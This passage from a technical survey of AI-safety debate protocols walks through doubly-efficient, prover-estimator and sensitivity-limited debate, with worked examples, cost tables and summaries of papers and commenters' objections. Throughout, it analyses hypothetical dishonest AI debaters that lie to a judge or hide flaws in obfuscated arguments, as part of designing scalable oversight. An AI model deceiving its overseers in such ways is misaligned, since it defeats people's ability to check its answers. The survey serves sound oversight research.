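The researcher could also ask only whether caffeine helps students learn, and leave the plan to the AI. Alice then writes a plan, explains why each part is sound, and carries it out. The disputed calculation now includes checking the plan, but the rest of the protocol stays the same. Brown-Cohen and colleagues conclude that if people could confirm a solution by thinking about it for an extremely long time, two competing AIs can reduce the human judgement needed to a fixed amount.

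The theorem's time limit for the honest debater applies only once it has the plan. Finding a good plan may take far longer than checking one.

### Doing without the second debater

Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026) object in *How to Avoid Debate* that debate needs two equally capable AIs, one of which is truthful. The objection about equal capability is weaker against doubly-efficient debate, whose theorems hold even when the dishonest debater is far stronger. But one of the AIs still has to play the honest strategy, and the theorems do not show that training will produce such an AI.

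Their alternative uses a single AI and works when the calculation is robust, meaning its result stays the same if a small fraction ε of the human answers change. In one version, the judge needs to check only on the order of 1/ε answers. A single-AI method needs some condition of this kind. Chen and colleagues cite a proof by Barbara, Chiesa and Guan that no such method works for every calculation, since the judge would have to check every answer if the result depended on all of them.

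When judgements are fixed, debate doesn't need robustness, because the second debater, Bob, can find the single wrong answer himself. When judgements vary, debate needs the Lipschitz condition, which limits the effect of slightly changing the probabilities of all the answers, whereas robustness limits the effect of completely changing a few of them.

### Twenty-three bits for a million steps

A judge who checks only one step still has to read a message saying where it is. *Debate is efficient with your time* counts this reading too. Its measure, debate query complexity, is the smallest number of bits that a judge must be able to read, from the input and the debaters' messages together, so that the honest debater can always force the right verdict. The messages can be any length, because only the bits that the judge reads count.

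The paper describes a calculation as a circuit, a network of gates that each combine two bits into one, for instance with "and" or "or". The circuit's size, s, is its number of gates. Suppose Alice claims the circuit outputs 0 and Bob claims it outputs 1.

1. Alice writes down the value of every gate, which takes s bits.
2. Bob writes the number of a gate whose value does not follow from its two inputs. A number that can pick out any of s gates has log₂ s bits. If Alice's own record ends in a 1, Bob names the last gate.
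3. The judge reads Bob's number, Alice's value for that gate, and the values of its two inputs. Bob wins if the gate is wrong or if it is the last gate and has the value 1. Otherwise Alice wins.

The judge reads log₂ s bits for the gate's number, one for its recorded value and two for its inputs, so log₂ s + 3 bits are enough. The protocol gives the right verdict for the same reason as before. If the correct output is 1, either Alice's record ends in a 1 or it has a first wrong gate, which Bob can name.

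A circuit with 2²⁰ gates has 1,048,576 steps, but the judge reads only 23 bits, 20 of which are the address of the disputed step.

The debaters could instead trace a single path from the output back to the input, as in the original debate game, with one debater choosing which input to follow at each gate. The judge would read one bit per layer, plus the input bit at the end. For a circuit with a million gates in 1,000 layers, the judge would read 1,001 bits, compared with 23 when Bob names a gate directly.

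The judge already reads close to the minimum possible. A judge who reads k bits, using each one to decide where to look next, has fewer than 2^k positions to choose from in total, so if the answer depends on every bit of a million-bit input, the judge must read at least 20 bits. The paper also proves that a judge who chooses at random where to look, and may be wrong up to a third of the time, can lower this minimum by at most about three bits.

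The same trick proves the paper's main result, that O(log n) queries are enough to decide anything debate can efficiently decide. The debaters first hold an ordinary debate. Then Alice writes out, gate by gate, the calculation the judge would have used to reach a verdict, and Bob disputes one gate. If that calculation had a billion gates, the real judge would read 33 bits. Repeating the trick on the new judge doesn't reduce the number further, since each repetition adds three bits and may save nothing.

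All of this assumes debaters with unlimited computing power. The assumption makes little difference for a known circuit with a million gates, because an ordinary computer can work out every gate. But for the hardest problems in PSPACE, Alice and Bob must already have played a perfect debate before the dispute over the gate begins, and all known methods for that take exponential time. The paper leaves open whether so few queries would be enough for debaters with limited computing power. The proof also needs a judge whose reasoning both debaters can write out as a circuit, which isn't possible for a person and is hardly practical for a large language model.

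### Someone has to write the whole argument

Doubly-efficient debate limits the debaters' work to roughly the length of an argument that a person could check step by step, but that argument may be exponentially long. In a decomposition tree of width q and depth d, Alice's record must cover all q^d pieces at the bottom, and Bob must work through them to find an error. The judge still answers only one query. The table assumes that each piece costs a debater a thousandth of a cent.

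| Width | Depth | Judge queries | Pieces for each debater | Cost for each debater |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5 | 6 | 1 | 15,625 | $0.16 |
| 5 | 12 | 1 | 244 million | $2,400 |
| 5 | 20 | 1 | 95 trillion | $950 million |

This is the running time that Li and colleagues call infeasible in most cases.

An AI may also know an answer without having an argument that people can check. Suppose it reaches a conclusion in 1,000 steps of its own, using rules of thumb from its training, and a person would need 1,000 smaller steps to check each of these. The full record would then have a million steps. Alice could instead write down only her own 1,000 steps, let Bob dispute one, and then write out the 1,000 smaller steps for that one, which makes 2,000 steps in total.

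But Bob would have to know which of Alice's 1,000 steps is wrong before anyone has written out the details. In an obfuscated argument he doesn't know, so he has to work through all million small steps, and the saving disappears. Brown-Cohen and colleagues end by asking whether some kind of debate always gives the honest side an efficient strategy, even when nobody can write out an argument of polynomial length for people to check.

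## Prover-estimator debate, in which the dispute is over probabilities

In the protocols described so far, an honest Bob can be sure of winning only if he can find the faulty part of Alice's argument. *Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen and Irving, 2025) makes his job easier by having him say how likely each part is to be right. Alice then has to show that one of his probabilities is wrong. If Bob knows that the argument is wrong somewhere but doesn't know where, he can spread his doubt over all the parts.

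### Rules and payments

Alice is the prover and Bob is the estimator. A debate runs as follows:

1. Alice says whether a claim is true, and Bob gives the probability that it is. A random draw turns his probability into "true" or "false", and Alice receives a small opening payment if the result matches her answer.
2. Alice says whether Bob's probability is too low, too high or about right, and breaks the claim into subclaims.
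3. Bob gives a probability for each subclaim, which may depend on the answers to the subclaims before it.
4. A random draw from these probabilities marks each subclaim true or false. A rule fixed in advance then works out whether the original claim is true, which tests whether Bob's new numbers fit his old one.
5. Alice picks one subclaim, and steps 2 to 4 repeat with that subclaim as the claim.
6. Once a claim is small enough, the judge decides it directly, and the verdict replaces the random draw.

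Each test in steps 4 and 6 pays Alice

w × a × (v − p).

Here p is Bob's probability for the claim, and v is 1 if the claim comes out true and 0 if false. The factor a is 1 if Alice said "too low", −1 if she said "too high" and 0 if she said "about right". The weight w grows by a fixed factor each round. Bob loses whatever Alice gains. If Bob gave a claim 30%, Alice said this was too low, and his estimates for the subclaims imply 80%, she gains 0.5w on average.

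The judge answers one query per debate, in the last step. Alice has to supply the evidence for that query without seeing the rest of the debate, as a saved copy does under cross-examination.

### One bug in ten functions

Suppose Alice claims that a program is correct because each of its ten functions is correct. Bob knows that the program contains a bug because it failed a test. Exactly one function is faulty, but neither debater can tell which.

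Bob gives the whole program a 0% chance of being correct, and Alice misses the opening payment. He then gives the first function a 90% chance. If he also gave each of the other nine an independent 90% chance, all ten would be correct in 35% of the draws. Alice could say that his 0% for the program was too low and collect 0.35w on average.

Bob avoids this by making his estimates depend on each other. He gives the second function an 8/9 chance of being correct if the first is correct, the third a 7/8 chance if the first two are, and so on, until the tenth gets 0% if the other nine are correct. Every draw then contains exactly one faulty function, which fits his 0% estimate for the program, and each function still has an overall 90% chance of being correct.

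Suppose Alice now disputes the 90% for the first function and the judge checks it. The table gives her reward as a multiple of w.

| Alice says that 90% is | Function is correct (90% of cases) | Function is faulty (10% of cases) | Average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| too low | +0.1 | −0.9 | 0 |
| about right | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| too high | −0.1 | +0.9 | 0 |

Alice gains nothing on average, whatever she says. In the original game, Bob would have had to pick a function, and Alice would have won nine times out of ten.

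If the function is too long for the judge, Alice splits it into ten blocks. Bob gives each block a 99% chance of being correct and arranges his estimates so that at most one block is faulty in any draw. A faulty block then appears in a tenth of the draws, matching his earlier estimate of 90%. His doubt about each piece shrinks with every split. In an obfuscated argument with one wrong step among 1,024, his doubt would end at about 0.1% per step, and Alice would still gain nothing on average.

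### What Bob still has to know

Bob can safely doubt every function equally only if Alice can do no better than guess where the bugs are. Suppose half of her bugs are in the longest function, and she knows this. If Bob gives that function 90%, she says "too high" and gains 0.4w on average. To prevent this, Bob has to notice the pattern and lower his estimate to 50%.

The proof constructs Bob's estimates by correcting such mistakes one at a time. He starts by treating every combination of answers as equally likely. Whenever Alice has a way to predict the direction of his errors, he adjusts the estimates to remove her advantage. Each correction moves his estimates closer to the truth on average. Ignoring a factor that depends on the number of subclaims, reducing Alice's advantage below δ takes on the order of 1/δ² corrections, or 10,000 when δ is one percentage point. This number does not depend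 on how hard the bug is to find.

In the comments on the post, a reader asked what happens if Alice knows where the flaw is and Bob doesn't. Irving answered that the theory assumes both debaters have the same heuristics, as they would if they were the same or similar models. He thinks Alice should not be able to hide things from Bob if Bob can also see her reasoning or her context. A much stronger or very different Alice could find arguments that Bob has no defence against. The assumption of shared heuristics makes this theory stricter than doubly-efficient debate, where the dishonest side may have unlimited computing power.

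### Why an honest prover needs a stable argument

Bob can also lie when the program is correct and Alice says so. Suppose he again gives the program a 0% chance of being correct and each function a 90% chance, with one function faulty in every draw. These probabilities are consistent, so Alice gains nothing from the first test. Bob is wrong by 100 percentage points about the program but by only ten about each function. If Alice splits a function into ten blocks, his error shrinks to one point per block, and if she splits a block into ten lines, to a tenth of a point per line.

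Suppose a claim rests on five studies and is true if most of them are right. All five are right, but Bob gives the claim 0%. His numbers are consistent only if at least three studies come out wrong in every draw, so he has to give at least one study a 60% or higher chance of being wrong. If each study rests on a majority of five supports, and each support on a majority of five more, he must still be off by at least 36 points somewhere in the next layer and by at least about 22 in the layer after that.

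The table compares the two arguments after three splits, assuming the weight quadruples each round. If the opening payoff has a weight of 1, the judge's test has a weight of 256.

| Structure at every split | Bob's error on the original claim | His smallest possible error on the last piece | What the judge's test pays Alice |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All ten subclaims must be true | 100 points | 0.1 points | 0.26 |
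| Most of five subclaims must be true | 100 points | 21.6 points | 55 |

In the chain, Alice loses 1 point at the opening and recovers only 0.26, so Bob gains by lying. With the majority votes, he loses far more than he gained. If the weights grew more than tenfold each round, the honest prover would win with the chain as well. But for an argument with 1,000 pieces, the opening loss would then be less than a thousandth of the judge's weight, so training would need about as many debates to detect it as there are pieces to check.

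The formal condition, (ε, ρ)-stability, requires that if each subclaim's probability, given any answers to the earlier ones, shifts by less than ε, then the main claim's probability shifts by less than ρε. Here ρ is below 1, and the main theorem uses one half. So if Bob's numbers are consistent and his error about a claim is larger than ρε, his error about at least one subclaim must be ε or more. The honest prover can follow such errors down through the subclaims to the judge.

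For ε = 10% and ρ = ½, the probability of the main claim may shift by at most five percentage points. If each of the five studies has an independent 10% chance of being wrong, most of them are wrong in 0.9% of cases, so the majority vote meets the condition. A chain of five links with the same chance of error fails 41% of the time, and a chain of two fails 19% of the time, so neither meets it. Li and colleagues use a related measure that also admits arguments in which errors grow from layer to layer, but it requires more resources.

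Scientists already make a similar demand of meta-analyses, which combine the results of earlier studies. They often leave out one study at a time and check whether the conclusion changes.

Brown-Cohen and Irving point out that the protocol needs stability to be useful, but not to be safe. A dishonest prover gains nothing from an unstable argument, because the estimator's strategy works against unstable arguments too. But an honest prover may gain nothing from one either, so the protocol might fail to produce an answer.

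### How much work the theorem allows

Let n be the length of the question, and suppose a person would need on the order of n^c steps to check the full argument. If this argument has a stable decomposition and Alice can answer every subclaim in it, an honest Alice earns on average at least (1 − ε)/n against any Bob, however much computing power he has.

For every strategy that Alice might use, there is also an estimator who keeps her average payment below

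(share of questions she answers correctly)/n + η.

Bob can make η as small as he likes by computing more. He runs copies of Alice's strategy, so the theorem gives his work relative to hers. This bound holds even if her subclaims are unstable or impossible for either debater to answer.

The protocol needs fewer debates because it ignores errors too small to matter. Suppose a claim has 1,000 subclaims, each with 1,000 pieces below it, and ε is 10%. An opponent who picks branches at random needs about a million debates to find one faulty piece. In a stable argument, only errors of at least ε matter in each of the two layers, so the search takes about (1/ε)², or 100, debates, leaving out constant factors.

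The theorem's actual numbers are much less favourable. Bob has to notice differences well below 1/n, which makes his work grow roughly as n³. Doubly-efficient debate takes work on the order of n^c, so the new protocol saves work only if c is above 3. At c = 3, the theorem's formulas already require more than 4,000 subclaims per claim. The bound on Bob's work also contains the factor 2^(2q), where q is the number of subclaims per claim. This factor doesn't grow with n, but for q = 4,000 it has over 2,400 digits, and no computer could do that much work. It arises because Bob writes down a probability for every combination of answers in the proof, which a trained model would not do. The theorem shows that honest estimates need not become exponentially harder as the question gets longer, but it gives no usable figure for how much work a real debate would take.

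### Correct on average, if Bob can adapt

The payment in any one debate is weak evidence of whether Alice's answer is correct. The theorem compares her average payments over many questions, so she may still be wrong on some of them. If ε is 1% and nearly all questions have suitable arguments, she answers more than 96% of the questions correctly at equilibrium.

The equilibrium is a Stackelberg equilibrium, in which one player commits to a strategy and the other then chooses the best reply. Here Alice commits first, and Bob's reply may depend on her strategy. If she has been hiding bugs in the longest function and starts hiding them in the shortest, he will lose with his old estimates until he adjusts them. Li and colleagues consider this much weaker than a game in which each side has an honest strategy that works against every opponent, and they expect training to be less stable and harder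 to carry out.

Training would therefore update Bob several times for each update to Alice, so that she always faces an opponent who has adapted to her. The theorem also implies that if Alice's average reward after training falls below a known threshold, developers can't conclude that she has learned to answer correctly. Her arguments may be too unstable, or she may not know the answers to her own subclaims.

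### Do true claims have stable arguments?

Barnes called the mathematics impressive but did not think it should change many minds about how serious a problem obfuscated arguments are. In her comments on Brown-Cohen and Irving's post, she noted that the condition excludes any argument in which errors can accumulate, including a proof that needs every step. She did not think the protocol solved her original examples. Rejecting everything that looks like an obfuscated argument always defeats such arguments, but it also rejects some honest ones.

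She saw two possible solutions. The first is that honest debaters may usually be able to find a short, stable argument for what they know. Perhaps the people in her physics debates had used the wrong tactics and should have relied more on independent lines of evidence. But she thought counterexamples were easy to find, such as a model that has learned to translate without seeing any translated text. The second is a protocol that can recognise when the debaters would know which branch contains a flaw. They would know this for the proof of a primality test, for example, because mathematicians can often tell quickly whether a proposed lemma is right.

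Irving agreed with her, and the post leaves open whether most questions have stable arguments. Its partial answer is that every argument a person could check step by step has a stable version if each human judgement in it has enough independent evidence. The proof replaces each judgement with a majority vote over several pieces of evidence, a method John von Neumann used to build reliable machines from unreliable parts.

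But someone has to know that the evidence is independent. If five studies all use the same data set, which has a 10% chance of being wrong, the majority is wrong 10% of the time, instead of the 0.9% expected if each study had an independent 10% chance of being wrong. Asking the judge about each study separately would not reveal the shared data set. The judge has to know how the studies were produced, or the debaters have to debate that too.

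For some questions, it is unclear what would count as independent evidence. Jacob Pfau suggested testing debaters on whether a textbook uses one theorem in its proof of another, a proof that only the debaters can see. A dishonest debater could present a different proof that is also correct, so the honest one would have to argue about which proof is more natural for a textbook.

### Stability by restating the question

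Stability alone is easy to get, because one can rewrite a question so that every fact has many supports. Suppose a function f is a straight line. Then f(0) equals both 2f(1) − f(2) and 4f(3) − 3f(4), and other pairs of points give as many more ways to calculate it as one wants. Mathematicians can extend any function of yes-or-no inputs to a polynomial with similar redundancy, called its multilinear extension. A majority vote over the different calculations would then make the argument stable.

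Irving used this example to explain why the theorem also requires Alice to know the answers to her subclaims, a condition called A-provability. A polynomial with 100 inputs combines up to 2^100 (about 10^30) values of the original function. Alice could write down any number of claims about the polynomial's values, but she would usually have no practical way to tell which are true. The argument also has to stay compact, since each extra piece of evidence adds to the debaters' work.

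### A judge with predictable mistakes

Another commenter, Charlie Steiner, asked about a judge who finds positive-sounding claims probable and negative-sounding ones improbable. Alice writes the subclaims and picks which one to dispute, so she could word them to make the judge's probabilities inconsistent. Bob would then lose either for disagreeing with the judge or for contradicting his own earlier estimate.

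Irving replied that such a bias could make the result unsafe even if someone followed every branch of the tree, and that debate is only a faster way to evaluate that tree. He thought some protocols might withstand some kinds of systematic error, and called this a big issue that needs more work. He was particularly concerned about using AI for safety research, because people like to be optimistic about new safety schemes.

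### Can training find the estimator?

The theorem shows that a good estimator of limited size exists, but not that anyone can find it. The proof's correction procedure requires the right answers at every step, and computing them would take exponential time. Training would have to find similar estimates using only the rewards, which depend on the judge's verdicts at the bottom of the tree.

The rewards for honesty and lying differ by only about 1/n of the largest reward, so training needs on the order of n debates to get a useful signal. At two minutes per verdict, judges would need over 300 hours to decide 10,000 debates about a 10,000-bit question.

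Brown-Cohen and Irving say the biggest empirical question is how to design a workable training setup, and they suspect that the protocol as written is too restrictive for one. They suggest keeping its main features: Alice proposes the argument and chooses what to dispute, Bob expresses uncertainty, and Alice gains only by predicting the direction of his errors. Pfau thought debate's practical value would depend on the cost of such training. He expected language models trained on tasks with checkable answers to be usable on less clear-cut questions, such as which experiment to run next, so debate would have to make them more reliable on those questions at an acceptable cost.

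## A protocol that rejects arguments a few errors could overturn

Prover-estimator debate gives correct answers only on average over many questions, and only if Bob keeps adapting to Alice's habits. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li et al.) removes both limitations with simpler rules. Bob works out how easily a few wrong subclaims could overturn Alice's conclusion. If they could overturn it too easily, he wins at once. Otherwise he draws one subclaim at random, and the debate continues on that subclaim. He doesn't have to know which subclaims are wrong, or how likely each one is to be wrong.

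### The rules

Before the debate, everyone agrees on the rule for combining subclaims, the depth d and a limit ρ on how sensitive an argument may be. Alice says whether the original claim is true, and each layer then has three steps:

1. Alice splits the current claim into q subclaims and says whether each is true. If the rule, applied to these answers, contradicts what she said about the claim, she loses.
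2. Bob calculates how sensitive the split is. If the result is above the limit, Alice loses.
3. Otherwise Bob draws one subclaim, with probabilities that come from the same calculation, and it becomes the next claim.

The judge decides the last subclaim, and Alice wins if the verdict matches her answer. She loses if it doesn't, or if she proposes a split that the judge cannot easily recognise as valid.

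Li and colleagues give the example of an AI agent that has written a quantitative social science paper. The paper relies on a statistical assumption that a reader would accept if most of the published papers in the field were correct and supported it.

### Ninety-nine papers

Suppose the field has 99 papers and Alice says that 66 of them support the assumption. A majority is 50, so if she is wrong about the assumption, at most 49 papers really support it, and at least 17 of her 66 must be wrong. If Bob picks one of the 66 at random, he has at least a 17 in 66 chance, about 26%, of picking a wrong one. He can ignore the 33 papers that Alice has already conceded. More errors raise his chance, and if all 66 papers used the same faulty data set, he would be certain to pick a wrong one.

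If Alice says only 50 papers support the assumption, a single wrong paper overturns her conclusion, and Bob may have to check all 50 to find it. The sensitivity ρ of a split is the number of papers she relies on divided by the number that would have to be wrong to overturn her conclusion.

| Papers said to support the claim | Wrong papers needed to overturn it | ρ | Bob's lowest chance of picking a wrong one |
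| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 99 | 50 | 1.98 | 51% |
| 80 | 31 | 2.58 | 39% |
| 66 | 17 | 3.88 | 26% |
| 55 | 6 | 9.17 | 11% |
| 50 | 1 | 50 | 2% |

With a limit of 4, Alice needs at least 66 papers.

If the claim is true only when every subclaim is true, and Alice says that all 99 are, then ρ is 99. But ρ also depends on which side she takes. If she says the claim is false because one particular subclaim is false, her conclusion can be wrong only if that subclaim is true, so ρ is 1 and Bob goes straight to it. Showing that a contract contains a bad clause therefore takes little work under this protocol, while showing that it contains none takes about as much work as reading it.

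### Fractional block sensitivity

Simple division works for a majority vote because all the supporting papers count equally. For other rules, Li and colleagues use a measure from complexity theory called fractional block sensitivity. A set of subclaims is a sensitive block if reversing Alice's answers to exactly those subclaims reverses the conclusion. In the example with 66 supporting papers, any 17 of them form a sensitive block.

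One could measure sensitivity by counting how many sensitive blocks fit side by side without sharing a subclaim. Three groups of 17 fit into 66 papers, with 15 papers left over. The fractional version also makes use of the leftovers. As Ben-David, Hatami and Tal (2016), in *Low-Sensitivity Functions from Unambiguous Certificates*, describe it, one gives each sensitive block B a weight w_B, so that the blocks containing any one subclaim have a total weight of at most 1. The sensitivity is the largest total weight that this allows:

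ρ = max Σ_B w_B, where w_B ≥ 0 and Σ_{B containing i} w_B ≤ 1 for every subclaim i.

This is a linear program, an optimisation problem in which the goal and all the constraints are sums. Every such program has a partner, called its dual. Here the dual puts weights t_i on the subclaims instead of the blocks, requires every sensitive block to contain a weight of at least 1, and makes the total as small as possible:

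ρ = min Σ_i t_i, where t_i ≥ 0 and Σ_{i in B} t_i ≥ 1 for every sensitive block B.

The two programs always have the same optimal value. For the 66 papers, giving every group of 17 the same small weight yields a total of 66/17 in the first program. In the second, giving each paper a weight of 1/17 gives every group of 17 a weight of exactly 1, also for a total of 66/17. Since no total in the first program can exceed a total in the second, both solutions are optimal.

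Bob uses the second program. He divides each weight by the total and draws subclaim i with probability

p_i = t_i / Σ_j t_j.

Each of the papers has a probability of 1/66, but the probabilities need not be equal. Suppose a treatment counts as effective if its main trial and at least two of three follow-up studies are sound, and Alice says that all four are. The sensitive blocks are the main trial by itself and any two of the follow-ups. The best weights are 1 for the trial and ½ for each follow-up, for a total of 2.5. Bob therefore checks one study, choosing the trial 40% of the time and each follow-up 20% of the time. If the conclusion is wrong, he has at least a 40% chance of picking an unsound study. If he chose evenly among the four, he would pick a faulty trial only 25% of the time.

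Li and colleagues show that the robustness Chen and colleagues require for their single-AI method amounts to giving every answer the same weight. Fractional block sensitivity is therefore the more flexible condition.

An arbitrary rule with q subclaims can have almost 2^q sensitive blocks, and the second program has one constraint for each block. With 99 subclaims, Bob could not list them all. The calculation is practical only for rules with a simple structure, such as a majority vote.

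### Why a lie can be followed to the bottom

Suppose Alice's answer about the original claim is wrong, and let B now be the set of subclaims she answered wrongly. The rule gives the correct conclusion when applied to the correct answers and the wrong one when applied to hers. So B cannot be empty, and reversing her answers in B reverses the conclusion, which makes B a sensitive block.

Bob's weights add up to at least 1 on every sensitive block, including this one, and they add up to at most ρ overall, since otherwise Alice would have lost already. He therefore draws a subclaim from B with probability

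Σ_{i in B} t_i / Σ_i t_i ≥ 1/ρ.

When he does, Alice is defending a false answer again, one layer further down, and the same argument applies. After d layers, the chance that she has either broken a rule or is still defending a false answer is at least

(1/ρ)^d = ρ^(−d).

The judge then rejects the last answer. Bob doesn't need to know which subclaims are in B. Alice may invent each split after seeing his previous draw, and she may choose subclaims that neither debater can answer, but neither lowers his chance of success below ρ^(−d). In the physics debates, the liar succeeded because the honest debater could not find the faulty branch better than at random. Bob also chooses at random here, but the limit on sensitivity ensures that he succeeds often enough.

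### The cost at depth three

Suppose each paper counts as support only if a majority of 99 pieces of evidence back it, and each piece of evidence counts only if a majority of 99 observations back it. The tree then has 99³ = 970,299 end points. If Alice claims 66 supporting subclaims at every split, each debate has at least a (17/66)³ chance, or about 1 in 59, of catching a lie.

So a liar can survive a single debate up to 98% of the time. But an honest Alice never loses if the judge makes no mistakes, so one loss is enough to reject her answer. About 175 debates catch a lie with 95% probability, and another 175 reduce the chance of missing it to about 0.25%. The table shows how the numbers grow, assuming each verdict takes two minutes.

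| Layers | End points | Chance of catching a lie in one debate | Debates needed for 95% | Judge's time |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 99 | 26% | 11 | 22 minutes |
| 2 | 9,801 | 6.6% | 44 | 1.5 hours |
| 3 | 970,299 | 1.7% | 174 | 5.8 hours |
| 6 | 941 billion | 0.03% | about 10,300 | 340 hours |
| 10 | 9 × 10¹⁹ | 0.0001% | 2.3 million | 78,000 hours |

At three layers, checking every end point would take over 32,000 hours, so the protocol saves a great deal of time. The number of debates still grows exponentially with depth, but each further layer multiplies it by about 3.9, while multiplying the number of end points by 99. For N end points, the number of debates grows roughly as N^0.3.

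The work of checking grows because tolerance for errors shrinks with every layer. To overturn the conclusion, 17 papers have to be wrong, each of them needs 17 wrong pieces of evidence, and each of those needs 17 wrong observations. That makes 4,913 wrong observations, or half a percent of the total. An argument that withstands errors in a quarter of its supporting subclaims at every split can therefore still fail when a very small share of the observations at the bottom are wrong.

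The protocol doesn't reduce the judge's work when an argument depends on every step. If Alice splits a chain of 1,024 steps in half ten times, each split has a sensitivity of 2, and the chance of catching a single wrong step is 1 in 1,024, the same as picking a step at random. A judge would need about 3,070 debates, roughly three times the number of steps in the argument. If the sensitivity limit is below 2, Alice loses at the first split. Li and colleagues describe the limit as a trade-off between allowing more sensitive arguments and reducing the computation needed to check them.

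### Why no protocol can do much better

Li and colleagues also prove that checking such a tree takes at least ρ^d queries, up to a constant factor. This holds even if Bob and the judge act as one checker that sees the whole tree in advance, can question Alice freely, and can choose each query after seeing the answers to the earlier ones.

Imagine a world in which Alice's conclusion is true, and record how often the checker looks at each end point. The first linear program shows that at every split, some sensitive block receives at most 1/ρ of the checker's attention. Choosing such a block at the top, and then another below each of its members, gives a set of end points that receives at most ρ^(−d) of the attention but can overturn the whole conclusion. Now imagine a second world in which people's judgements are reversed on exactly these end points. Alice's conclusion is false there, but a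 checker who makes m queries will notice a difference with a probability of at most

m / ρ^d.

A checker with an error rate of at most ε in both worlds therefore needs at least (1 − 2ε)ρ^d queries. In the three-layer example, a checker who always accepts a true conclusion and rejects a false one 95% of the time needs at least 56 queries. The protocol uses 174, so no design could cut the work to less than about a third of that.

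The number of queries here includes Bob's own predictions of what a person would say, so the bound does not contradict doubly-efficient debate, in which people answer a single query but Bob goes through all q^d pieces himself. Here, he could also make the 174 draws himself and show the judge only a piece he believes is false. This would save the judge time but not reduce the total number of predictions and verdicts.

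The power of d comes from an older result in *Composition limits and separating examples for some Boolean function complexity measures* (Gilmer, Saks and Srinivasan, 2013). When the outputs of one rule become the inputs of another, the sensitivity of the combined rule is at most the product of the two rules' sensitivities, and under fairly general conditions it equals that product.

Li and colleagues call their protocol instance-optimal because the bound holds for each particular tree, not just the worst one. This assumes that the end points are all different questions. The same claim may have another tree with lower sensitivity, which Alice is free to use.

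### Human judgement as a black box

The second imagined world is possible only because the theory treats human judgement as a black box. The checker sees only verdicts, and any set of them could be reversed while the others stayed the same, so it can't infer one verdict from another.

Real judgements are connected. For example, someone who decides that a data set is fabricated will reject every paper that relies on it. A checker who knew enough about such connections could settle many end points with one query, so the lower bound would no longer apply.

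Mathematical structure in the answers could greatly reduce the number of checks needed. Suppose the answers to 1,000 questions were numbers lying on a straight line. Two different lines meet at most once, so if Alice claimed the wrong line, at least 999 of her answers would be wrong and a single random check would almost certainly expose her. Chen and colleagues use the fact that two different polynomials of low degree also agree at only a few points. When the answers follow such a polynomial, their protocol needs only one query, although it is secure only against a prover with limited computing power. They consider it a first step towards handling judgements that a simple machine-learning model could learn.

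Nobody has shown that human judgement has a structure like this. Interactive proofs need the code of a calculation, and Li and colleagues think it implausible that such proofs could be adapted to human judgement. They leave open whether some weaker assumption would help.

### Guarantees on each question

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) gives the formal version of the earlier protocol. Chen, Li and Xun found an error in its main theorem, and a revision in July 2026 corrected it. The original condition did not account for Bob's ability to let studies fail together. Under that condition, a majority of five studies, each with a 10% chance of being wrong, seemed to fail in at most 0.9% of cases. But if a random three of the five are wrong in one sixth of the draws, and none are wrong in the rest, each study is still wrong 10% of the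 time and the majority fails 17% of the time. The corrected condition allows for this and is equivalent to a limit on fractional block sensitivity, so the two protocols now cover the same arguments.

In the revised version, training also needs on the order of ρ^d debates before it gives a useful signal. Li and colleagues mainly improve the guarantee. In their new protocol, Bob has the same chance of catching a lie on every question, whatever strategy Alice uses. He also needs far less computation than in the earlier protocol, where the revised proof allows his work to contain a factor of 2^(3q), which has 90 digits when q is 99.

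Li and colleagues describe honesty as a dominant strategy for both sides, meaning it is best whatever the opponent does. This is clearly right for an Alice who can meet all the conditions, because she always wins. It is true for Bob only in a looser sense, because if he happened to know where the error was, he would do better to go straight to it than to draw at random. Following the rules hardly requires an AI, since an ordinary program could solve the linear program and make the draw. The protocol doesn't use the fact that Bob can solve the same problems as Alice, and Li and colleagues ask whether a better one could.

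Li and colleagues did not train any models to test whether dominant strategies make training easier. In *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate*, Lechner, Pathak and colleagues (2026) point out that most debate theory assumes the debaters already know the judge's standards. In their model, the debaters have to learn these standards from the verdicts. They construct cases in which two opposing debaters can never learn the right answers, while two cooperating debaters learn them after a fixed number of mistakes.

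Wrong verdicts are also a problem. If the judge wrongly rejects 1% of true end points, an honest Alice has only a 17% chance of surviving 174 debates. Requiring several losses before rejecting her would help, but catching a liar would then take more debates. In learning, a few wrong verdicts can cause many mistakes. Lechner and colleagues describe cases in which the best learner makes only m mistakes with a perfect judge but at least on the order of m × k mistakes when k verdicts are wrong. In ordinary online learning, where the learner sees the right answer after each guess, k wrong labels cause only about k extra mistakes, plus terms that grow more slowly.

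### What an honest Alice must be able to do

An honest Alice always wins if, at every point that Bob's draws might reach, she can find a valid split, she knows the correct answer to every subclaim in it, and the sensitivity stays within the limit. In the three-layer example, this means answering 297 subclaims per debate. Bob doesn't need to know the answers.

The protocol favours arguments that could survive some errors, but it can still punish Alice for making one. Suppose she is right about the assumption and correctly lists 65 papers as supporting it, but wrongly adds one more. In the one-layer version, the judge checks eleven randomly drawn papers, with a 15% chance of drawing the wrong one. She can protect herself by leaving out doubtful papers, since Bob never checks the ones she leaves out. If 75 papers seem to support the claim and she is unsure about nine of them, she can leave out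 the nine and still meet a limit of 4 with the other 66.

She cannot do this when the evidence is close. If exactly 50 of the 99 papers support the assumption, it is justified under the agreed rule, but an honest Alice loses as soon as she says so. Li and colleagues consider this reasonable where the evidence depends on imprecise human judgement. If people misjudge 2% of papers, there is a 64% chance that at least one of the 50 was misjudged, which is enough to overturn the result.

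This defence is weaker for a long mathematical proof, in which each step may be practically certain. A proof of 1,000 steps has a sensitivity of 1,000, and grouping the steps into layers does not lower it, because the layers' sensitivities multiply to at least 1,000. The protocol either rejects such a proof, even if it is correct, or needs about three times as many verdicts as the proof has steps. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest that the debaters write mathematical subclaims as formal proofs, which a program such as Lean can check, and debate only the claims that depend on noisy evidence. That would not help with a contract of 1,000 passages, because every passage has to be acceptable and only people can judge whether it is.

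## What language models do when they debate

Most of the protocols depend on debaters who can search for the decisive objection or the faulty step. Experiments can test whether language models do this, but most experimental debates have had between two and about ten statements, so they test the search only near the top of the tree.

### Consultancy, and stories that the judge cannot read

Experiments on debate usually compare it with consultancy, in which a single model argues for an answer and a weaker judge questions it before deciding. Consultancy stands in for ordinary training on human ratings, where the rater also hears only one side. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) points out that people who question one AI model before accepting its answer are in the same position as the consultancy judge.

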